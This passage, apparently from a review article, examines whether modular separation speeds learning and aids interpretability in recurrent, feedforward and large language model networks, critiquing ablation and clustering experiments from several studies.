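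The later improvement, from a few hundred trials to about 20, had a different cause. New stimuli tended to distort the common patterns, and the weight changes served mainly to cancel this distortion. Weight changes from earlier problems gradually made the patterns less sensitive to new stimuli, so each new problem needed smaller changes. In one example network, the size of the recurrent weight change explained about 70 per cent of the variation in the number of trials.

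Less interference therefore did speed up learning, but the interference came from new inputs affecting a part that every problem used, not from separate groups of connections for separate problems. Goudar and colleagues did not measure which connections each problem depended on, so the overlap in connections could be high or low. Their result does show that learning can become much faster while problems share most of their activity.

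Driscoll and colleagues ran a more selective test. They trained networks on other tasks, then froze everything except the cue weights for a new task. The new task, responding away from a remembered stimulus, requires a memory for the angle and a reversal. In a network of 256 units, this leaves 256 adjustable weights and freezes 65,536 recurrent weights.

| Earlier training | Parts available | Learning of the new task |
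|---|---|---|
| All 14 other tasks | Reversal and memory | Fast |
| Two tasks | Reversal and memory | About as fast |
| Two tasks | Memory but no reversal | Much slower, or failed |
| None | Neither | Much slower, or failed |

The two middle rows are the most useful comparison. Both groups of networks had learned two tasks, so the difference comes from which tasks they learned. Some networks without the reversal eventually found a new way to perform it through the cue weights alone, and still reused their existing memory.

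When the researchers held out each of the 15 tasks in turn, earlier training on the others helped networks learn most of them. But the two tasks that require judging whether successive stimuli match had steps that no other task provided, and networks learned them less well with frozen recurrent weights than when all weights could change. Freezing the recurrent weights also makes forgetting impossible, so the experiment shows what a network can do with its existing parts but doesn't show how an unfrozen network would balance old tasks against new ones.

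Both experiments are evidence against separation between tasks as the general explanation for fast learning. If each task had its own isolated module, a network that had learned the reversal for one task would have to learn it again for a new task. Separation between steps may still be useful, because a memory that doesn't depend on how the stimulus arrived is easier to use in a new task. The size of that benefit is unknown, because neither experiment compared networks with the same parts separated to different degrees. In the 1,000-task spiking study, more modular networks learned faster in some families of tasks and slower in others, so that study doesn't settle the question either.

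### Wiring as a head start

A network could also learn faster because of which connections it has, whatever their weights. To isolate this effect, a researcher would keep a trained network's connection mask, reset the weights to random values, and retrain. The control would be a network with a random mask that has the same number of connections, because having fewer connections might help by itself.

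Khona and colleagues made a closely related comparison, using masks they chose before training. They placed the units on a grid and permanently removed every recurrent connection longer than a distance $d$. On the 20-task set, these local networks learned faster than a fully connected network of the same size at every $d$ they tried. They also learned faster than smaller, fully connected networks with a similar number of weights. This was true even at $d=0$, where units connect only to themselves, so modular wiring can't explain the faster learning.

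On the harder set of 84 tasks, the best results came from intermediate distances. The table shows accuracy after 10,000 training steps.

| Network | Recurrent weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Local, 2,500 units, $d=6$ | 282,000 | 0.799 |
| Local, 2,500 units, $d=10$ | 792,000 | 0.815 |
| Fully connected, 676 units | 457,000 | 0.69 |
| Fully connected, 2,500 units | 6,250,000 | 0.71 |
| Best with a sparsity penalty, 2,500 units | 687,000 | 0.73 |

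Random wiring with the same number of incoming connections for each unit did almost as well as local wiring, so most of the gain comes from sparsity rather than local groups. Khona and colleagues suggest that the small difference between the two may arise because very sparse random networks can break into disconnected pieces. A sparsity penalty gave a much smaller gain, probably because the network still has to train all its connections before the penalty removes most of them.

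Khona and colleagues think sparse networks learn faster because they have many units but relatively few weights to adjust. Starting conditions may also contribute. At $d=6$, each unit receives about 113 recurrent inputs, compared with 2,500 in the full network. If the starting weights have the same spread in both networks and the inputs are independent, the total input varies almost five times as much in the full network. To rule out this effect, researchers would need to tune the starting weights and learning rate separately for each network.

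These networks learned all their tasks together from random weights, so the speed-up applies to first learning. There is weaker evidence that a layout produced by earlier tasks helps with later ones. Liu and colleagues argue that modules in the wiring form a "robust substrate" for solving the same subtasks in future, but their comparisons of accuracy and sparsity don't measure future learning. The pruning result in *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* shows how well a trained network performs with fewer connections, not how quickly that wiring would learn from new random weights.

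Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks*, studied a series of tasks using modules they added by hand. The network reads a stream of binary digits and must report whether the last $N$ digits contain an odd number of 1s. Once it is more than 98 per cent accurate, $N$ goes up by one and the network gains a module of 5 to 20 units. The new module starts as a copy of the previous one and receives that module's activity along with the digits. All older modules stay frozen. The comparison network is a single pool of 20 to 128 units, which gains an output for each new $N$ but no extra units.

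Except with the smallest modules, the modular network solved a new value of $N$ in every epoch and reached $N=60$ in 60 epochs. One network reached $N=200$ before the researchers stopped it. The single pools levelled off much earlier.

The task has a structure that suits this chain of modules unusually well. Let $P_N(t)$ be the correct answer for the last $N$ digits at time $t$, with 1 for odd and 0 for even, and let $s_t$ be the newest digit. Then

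$$P_N(t) = s_t \oplus P_{N-1}(t-1)$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. For example, if the last three digits are 0, 1 and 1, the previous answer for two digits was 1, the new digit is 1, and the new answer is 0. In Hamidi and colleagues' network, each module receives the previous module's activity with a delay of one time step, which is exactly what the formula requires. A new module therefore only has to combine one old answer with one new digit, however large $N$ is.

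The modular network's speed probably comes largely from this reuse. Consistent with this, the links between modules mattered more than the connections inside them. Networks with five-unit modules still reached about $N=15$ when their recurrent weights were copied and frozen after the first task, but those with frozen links between modules failed from $N=3$ onwards.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modularity, because only the modular network grew and only its old parts were frozen during new training. Hamidi and colleagues matched the numbers of trainable weights at $N=30$, but by then the network with 15 units per module had 29 modules and 435 units, against 91 units in the matched single pool. They acknowledge that the modular network needs many units. Copying the old recurrent weights gave only a small benefit, so the main candidate explanations for the difference are growth,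 freezing and the chain itself. Testing a single pool that also gained units and froze its old ones would help to distinguish them.

### When separation helps and when it doesn't

Whether separation helps later learning depends partly on what the network has to learn next. Johnston and Fusi, in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, found that modular representations helped artificial networks learn new contexts related to those they already knew, but less structured representations were better for unrelated contexts. Networks learned new tasks quickly with either explicit modularity, where single units specialise, or implicit modularity, where only patterns across the population do, so the benefit doesn't require separate groups of units.

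Explicit modules emerged only when the network's starting activity was arranged in a particular way, a condition Korte and colleagues summarise as low-dimensional inputs. A small example suggests why. Suppose a stimulus $x$ and a context $c$ are each +1 or −1, and the network should answer $xc$, which is $x$ in one context and $-x$ in the other. A weighted sum of $x$, $c$ and a constant cannot give this answer, and one solution is to have different units handle the two contexts. If the starting activity already includes a direction that represents $xc$, the output weights can extract the answer from it without modules.

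The same example shows the advantage of less structure. With $x$, $c$, $xc$ and a constant available, a weighted sum can produce any pattern of answers to the four combinations of stimulus and context, even one unrelated to earlier tasks. A network that keeps only the directions it needed for its old tasks can learn related tasks with fewer adjustments, but it may have to learn new directions for an unrelated one. Training that produces modules might therefore make related tasks easier to learn and unrelated tasks harder.

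Separation is most useful when tasks conflict, are learned one after another and would otherwise use the same weights. There is strong evidence that it protects earlier tasks under these conditions, but this evidence comes mainly from networks with built-in modules or built-in rules for choosing weights. Modules that emerge in ordinary training protect earlier tasks less reliably, because later training can change the cue weights and connections that keep the modules separate.

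Separation makes little difference when the tasks follow the same rule, or when the starting weights are large enough that even very different tasks barely interfere with one another. It should also matter less for forgetting when the network is trained on old and new tasks together. If a modular network learns faster only because it is sparse, a randomly wired network with the same number of connections should learn nearly as fast.

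When a new task needs a step the network has already learned for an old one, isolating the two tasks means the network must relearn that step, and practice on the new task can't improve the old one. For related tasks, it is better to separate the steps that conflict and share the rest. The network that infers steps does this by design, and Driscoll and colleagues' networks partly learned to do it in training.

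## Does separation make a network easier to understand?

Understanding a network can mean finding the part that a task depends on, predicting what removing that part would do, or explaining how the network computes its answer. In the four-unit network with no shared connections, knowing that task B depends on 1→3 and 3→4 is enough to predict what cutting either would do. An explanation also includes the 0.5 that the cue subtracts, so researchers can use it to predict the effects of changes other than removal. For example, if the cue subtracted 0.7, the network would not respond to a stimulus of 0.6 in task B.

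The version of that network in which the tasks share all their connections is just as easy to explain, so an explanation doesn't require separation. Separation might still make an explanation easier to find in a large network.

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) use two similar criteria from earlier work. "Simulatability" is how easily a person can predict a model's output from its input and an explanation, and "decomposability" is how far the model's components make sense on their own. They point out that no formal measures exist for how accurate or manageable an interpretation is. The effects of removing a part are much easier to measure, and most of the evidence comes from measuring them.

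### Keeping one rule's connections

In feedforward networks trained with a sparsity penalty, the weights that Shi and colleagues selected for one arithmetic rule could largely perform it without the rest of the network. The result also held for a set of logic rules, for arithmetic on pairs of handwritten digits, and in a small transformer. Transformers combine the parts of their input through attention and have no recurrent connections.

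In three additional networks trained for a shorter period, the selected weights kept 95 per cent of the full network's accuracy on their rule. That figure overstates how well the selected weights did, because accuracy here means the share of correct bits rather than correct answers. The last seven bits of a product or a square are more often 0 than 1, so a network that always output zeros would get about 60 per cent of the bits right across the five rules. The full networks got 76 per cent, and 95 per cent of that is about 73 per cent, so the selected weights preserved roughly three-quarters of the improvement over answering zero. Shi and colleagues note that they selected and tested the weights on the same held-out examples, so the result doesn't show how well the selection works on new ones.

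Accuracy on the other rules fell, but in the feedforward networks much of this drop is not evidence of separation, because the output layout guarantees it. Each rule has its own seven output units, so a weight into the addition outputs cannot affect the answer for multiplication. Its importance for multiplication is exactly zero, and the multiplication mask excludes it. When only the weights in that mask remain, the addition outputs receive no signal and give the same answer to every question. This would happen even if all five rules shared every connection in the hidden layers.

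The apparent damage then depends on how often a constant answer is correct. In the logic tasks, each input bit is 1 with probability 0.3, so the correct answer to AND is 0 in 91 per cent of cases. An AND output that always gave 0 would look almost intact. Shi and colleagues attribute the differences between task families to overlap between the rules' computations, but constant answers could produce such differences too.

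Constant answers may also explain the small gaps between rules that appeared when $a^2$ or $b^2$ had extra weight in training. When the full network does worse on the other rules, a constant answer comes closer to matching its performance, and the gap shrinks. The small gaps are therefore weaker evidence of shared connections than they seem.

Csordás and colleagues avoided this problem in their LSTM by keeping the input and output weights for both sums and removing only hidden weights, and the damage was still selective. The feedforward experiments show that a small set of connections can be enough to perform a rule, but researchers have to remove that set and test the other rules to find out how its removal affects them.

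### Joining parts to compute something else

If a part really performs addition, it should be able to add numbers that come from another part. Shi and colleagues tested this by computing $a(a+b)$ in two ways, using the parts for simpler rules:

- In the sequential version, the addition part computes $a+b$, and the multiplication part then multiplies the result by $a$.
- In the parallel version, one part computes $a^2$ while another computes $ab$, and the addition part adds the results.

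Each part was a separate masked copy of the original network. The researchers converted its outputs to 0s and 1s before passing them on, and didn't retrain any weights. Keeping only seven bits at each step doesn't change the final answer. If $a=20$ and $b=10$, the sequential version computes $30 \times 20 = 600$, whose last seven bits represent 88. In the parallel version, 400 becomes 16 and 200 becomes 72, which also add up to 88.

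They tested both versions on 30 networks at each of four penalty strengths, including zero. The sequential version was slightly more accurate on average at every strength. At the two strongest penalties, both versions were at least as accurate as the full network on $a(a+b)$.

This tests the parts mostly on inputs that the researchers did not use to select them. Each network's examples covered only 5,000 of the 16,384 possible pairs of numbers. So when the addition part gives the right answer, about 70 per cent of the pairs that reach the multiplication part should be ones that the researchers had not used for training or for selecting weights.

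It is less clear that separation made the recombination possible, since recombination also worked without a sparsity penalty, using much larger and more diffuse parts. In principle, a researcher could also compute $a(a+b)$ without masks by running the whole network once, reading the addition outputs, and feeding them back in with $a$. Comparing the masked parts with this method would show whether isolating them helps. The published comparison is with the full network's direct answer, which may be less accurate simply because $a(a+b)$ is harder to learn in one step.

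Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they specified in advance the rules, the outputs and the way of combining them, and that the parts can work together only if one part's output suits the next part's input. This need for compatibility could be a serious obstacle in a recurrent network, because its parts exchange activity at every time step and nothing converts that activity into a standard format first. Shi and colleagues also warn that scoring weights one at a time can miss interactions and redundant pathways.

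### Modules for each direction of movement

Soligo and colleagues wanted to make, detect and test modules in agents that learn from rewards. Each agent chooses its next move on a small grid using a network that is feedforward rather than recurrent, with two hidden layers of 32 units. In one task, the agent has to reach the correct one of two keys. In the others, it has to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, on either a flat or a three-dimensional grid.

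During training, they penalized long connections and swapped units' positions, as Liu and colleagues did. They then removed the weakest weights and units and continued training without the penalty. The networks developed one module for each axis of movement. For example, one module used the horizontal positions of objects to select left or right movement.

To test the modules, the researchers set all the weights in one module to −50, which was meant to disable it. The table shows the results for two networks from the key task.

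| Connection cost | Module disabled | Up/down moves | Left/right moves | Episodes solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | None | 51% | 49% | 94% |
| Strong | Up/down | 2% | 98% | 35% |
| Strong | Left/right | 97% | 3% | 39% |
| Weak | None | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| Weak | Up/down | 5% | 95% | 40% |
| Weak | Left/right | 72% | 28% | 16% |

In the network with the strong penalty, knowing a module's axis was enough to predict which moves would almost disappear when that module was disabled. The prediction was less accurate in the other network, where disabling the left/right module still left 28 per cent of moves on that axis.

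The intervention may make the modules appear to fit their labels better than they do. Each module includes the output units for its own axis, and large negative weights into those units could suppress the corresponding moves regardless of what the rest of the module computes. Applying the same intervention to a random group of hidden units, together with the same output units, would test this.

Soligo and colleagues also report that disabling a module in the obstacle tasks did not raise the proportion of moves that ended in failure, and conclude that the remaining modules could still make decisions. But the agents took many more moves that neither reached the goal nor hit anything, which lowers the failure rate per move. In the three-dimensional example, disabling the forward/backward module reduced the number of successes per failure for left/right moves from 2.6 to about 0.5. Some of this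 decline is unavoidable, since an agent that rarely moves forward or backward often can't reach the goal.

The cleaner networks also performed worse. When modules first became visible, the success rate had fallen by 11 to 13 per cent in the obstacle tasks, though by less than 1 per cent in the key task. As the cost increased, the networks in the obstacle tasks relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles, until they used only the goal's position. Beyond a certain cost, both sparsity and performance collapsed. These networks were easier to understand partly because they didn't use information that a good agent would use. Explaining one of them also doesn't explain how a network trained without the cost solves the same task.

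### Does each unit belong to one module?

A list of modules is easiest to use if every unit belongs to exactly one. Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024), in *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, investigated whether such divisions matter to a network. They trained recurrent networks of 100 units, then used an algorithm that groups units whose activity is positively correlated and separates those whose activity is negatively correlated. The algorithm assigns each unit to a single module, so it can't detect partial membership, and the researchers could only test whether the boundaries it drew were informative.

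In a task that requires choosing the stronger of two noisy stimuli, they found four modules. Two responded to the fixation signal. The other two tracked the accumulated evidence, with activity rising in one as the evidence favoured stimulus 1 and in the other as it favoured stimulus 2. Removing the output connections of the module for stimulus 1 reduced accuracy to nearly zero on trials where stimulus 1 was correct, but did not affect accuracy on the other trials.

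This result fits the module's label, but it concerns two answers to one task. The network chooses an answer by comparing two output units. Without the connections that drive one unit, it will choose the other unit's answer on almost every trial and be right whenever that answer is correct. A more demanding experiment removed recurrent connections inside groups of units defined by their input weights. In 100 networks, removing connections from the group for one stimulus mainly weakened the network's response to that stimulus.

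The researchers also removed single units and compared how each removal changed the network's dynamics. Removing units with correlated activity tended to have similar effects. The correlation between similarity of activity and similarity of effect was 0.59 in a network trained to respond to one signal and not to another, and 0.26 in one trained on the choice task. Squaring these values, similarity of activity accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in the first network and 7 per cent in the second. So knowing a unit's module helps predict what removing that unit will do, but most of the effect remains unpredicted.

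When one network learned both tasks, its module boundaries differed enough between tasks that Tanner and colleagues could identify the current task from the boundaries alone. They take this to mean that a unit's module membership changes with the task. A single map of the modules would therefore be misleading for this network, even if a separate map for each task worked well.

The modules may also reflect the inputs more than the recurrent connections. The researchers ran untrained networks with the same input weights but different random recurrent weights. Their patterns of correlated activity were still similar, with an average correlation of 0.47. This result, like the self-connection control, indicates that related activity in a group of units is not enough to show that the connections between them form modules.

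### How an algorithm can create a boundary

A grouping algorithm can produce neat modules even if the network has no boundaries. Suppose a network stores an angle in a ring of units, and the correlation between two units is the cosine of the difference between their preferred angles. If you cut the ring in half, two units in the same half have an average correlation of $(2/\pi)^2$, or about 0.41, and two units in opposite halves have an average of −0.41. The halves look like two clear modules, but you would get the same averages wherever you cut the ring, and neighboring units on opposite sides of the cut are almost perfectly correlated.

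An algorithm can also detect several groups when there is only one. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) used a modularity score to choose the number of groups in each layer of a feedforward network, but found that the score fails when all the units belong to one group or each unit is its own group. They therefore added a test of whether two groups share fewer connected units in later layers than chance predicts. If the two groups don't, the method can merge them.

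Real parts can be hard to find as well. Patil and colleagues trained networks on a problem with two independent halves, each with its own inputs and outputs. They multiplied the absolute weights along every path from an input to an output and added up the products. Paths within each half were clearly stronger than those between halves in networks with one hidden layer, but not in networks with two or three, even though these deeper networks solved the problem perfectly. Ignoring signs may contribute to this, because two paths with strengths of +1 and −1 cancel in the network but add up to 2 in this measure. The two halves became visible after repeated pruning and retraining.

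Soligo and colleagues had a related problem. The standard algorithm often split modules that visibly ran from the inputs to the outputs. It compares the network with one in which any two units can connect, whereas a feedforward network only has connections between neighbouring layers. Their improved method merges groups to increase the sum of two scores. One is how much of a group's connection strength stays inside it:

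$$I(C) = \frac{W_{\text{int}}}{W_{\text{int}} + W_{\text{ext}}}$$

$W_{\text{int}}$ is the total absolute weight inside group $C$, and $W_{\text{ext}}$ is the total between $C$ and the rest of the network. The other score measures how closely the groups match those based on correlated activity, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance agreement. In the key task with the strongest cost, the new method raised this score from 0.15 to 0.65. Since the method merges groups partly to increase this score, the higher value is not independent evidence that the modules are real.

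Several controls can help to identify artificial boundaries, and the ring shows what each one can miss:

- **Shuffled networks.** Shuffling the weights or correlations also destroys the ring, so an arbitrary cut through the intact ring would easily beat this control.
- **Repeated runs and retraining.** Repeating the search on one network from different random starts would reveal that the cut keeps moving. Training new networks tests whether the same kinds of modules appear again.
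- **Ablation.** Removing a module should cause more selective damage than removing a random group of the same size. Half of the ring could pass this test too, because removing it would mainly disrupt memory for the angles in that half. A stricter test would also remove an equally large group that straddles the proposed boundary. If the damage is just as selective, the boundary has no special importance.

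Tanner and colleagues randomly reassigned the module labels 1,000 times and found that the real boundaries fitted the data better than the random ones. An arbitrary cut through a ring would also fit better than random boundaries, so moving the boundaries would be a useful addition to their removal experiments.

### Domains in large language models

Groups of neurons with different functions also appear in much larger networks that are not recurrent. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* examines neurons, rather than connections, in six transformers with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. It covers 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

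For each task, the researchers paired questions that differed slightly but had different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To estimate how much each neuron contributes to distinguishing the two answers, they multiplied the difference in its activity by the derivative of the model's preference for the correct answer. They then selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task.

On average, two tasks from the same domain had an overlap of 12.9 per cent, compared with 3.0 per cent for tasks from different domains. If overlap means intersection over union, a task shares about 23 per cent of its neurons with another task from the same domain and about 6 per cent with one from a different domain. Two random selections of this size would overlap by only about 0.05 per cent, or about 0.5 per cent if only a tenth of the neurons could matter for any task. Tasks from different domains therefore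 share fewer neurons than tasks from the same domain, but still many more than chance predicts.

The researchers also disrupted the selected neurons by giving them the activity they would have had for the alternative question:

| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Number of tasks | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the domain | Loss of accuracy in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
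| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Across all pairs of tasks, the average loss was 25.9 per cent within domains and 2.5 per cent between them. Formal reasoning dominates the within-domain figure because it has the most tasks. Giving each domain equal weight reduces the within-domain average to about 19 per cent.

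Several checks make it unlikely that the grouping algorithm created these domains. The pattern was similar in all six models, and clustering the tasks by their shared neurons recovered most of the four domains without using the labels. GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only the broad division between language and everything else. Disrupting neurons also caused the expected kinds of errors. When the researchers disrupted language neurons, the models made grammatical mistakes but mostly kept their reasoning ability. When they disrupted physical-reasoning neurons, the models wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

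Using these results, researchers can find neurons for a domain and predict roughly what disrupting them will do. The results don't explain how the neurons add numbers or infer what someone feels.

### From finding a part to explaining it

Isolating part of a network reduces how much a researcher has to explain, but that part can still be large. The smallest set of weights that Shi and colleagues selected for $a(a+b)$ contained about 2,200 of the network's 194,700 weights, or about 1.1 per cent. Knowing that these weights preserve the rule also does not reveal the steps of the calculation.

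An experiment by Soligo and colleagues shows that we can predict the effect of removing a module without being able to explain how the module works. In two key-task networks, one with a strong connection cost and one with a weak cost, disabling the module labelled left/right reduced left and right movement. They also reversed the sign of every parameter in the module. This made 99 per cent of the agent's moves left or right in the strong-cost network, but reduced these moves to 18 per cent in the weak-cost network. The label was not enough to predict the effect of the reversal.

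Driscoll and colleagues came closer to an explanation in recurrent networks. Clusters helped them locate the units involved in each step, but they explained the computation through its fixed points and the flow of activity around those points. A map of units would also fail to show the separation in Saha and colleagues' tanh networks, which is by direction of activity.

Sparsity can make a network easier to understand even when it has only one module. Soligo and colleagues also trained agents to play the video game Pong, in which a paddle moves along a single axis, and these agents' networks had no separate modules. Some of the networks won every game with 37 parameters, compared with 435 in the network trained without the connection cost. Because the sparse networks had so few connections, the researchers could see that strong ones still came from the input for the opponent's position, a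 weakness that earlier researchers had found in other Pong agents. The opponent always followed the ball, so its position was a useful clue in training but would mislead the agent if the opponent changed its strategy. When the researchers removed this input and retrained the agents, some still won every game.
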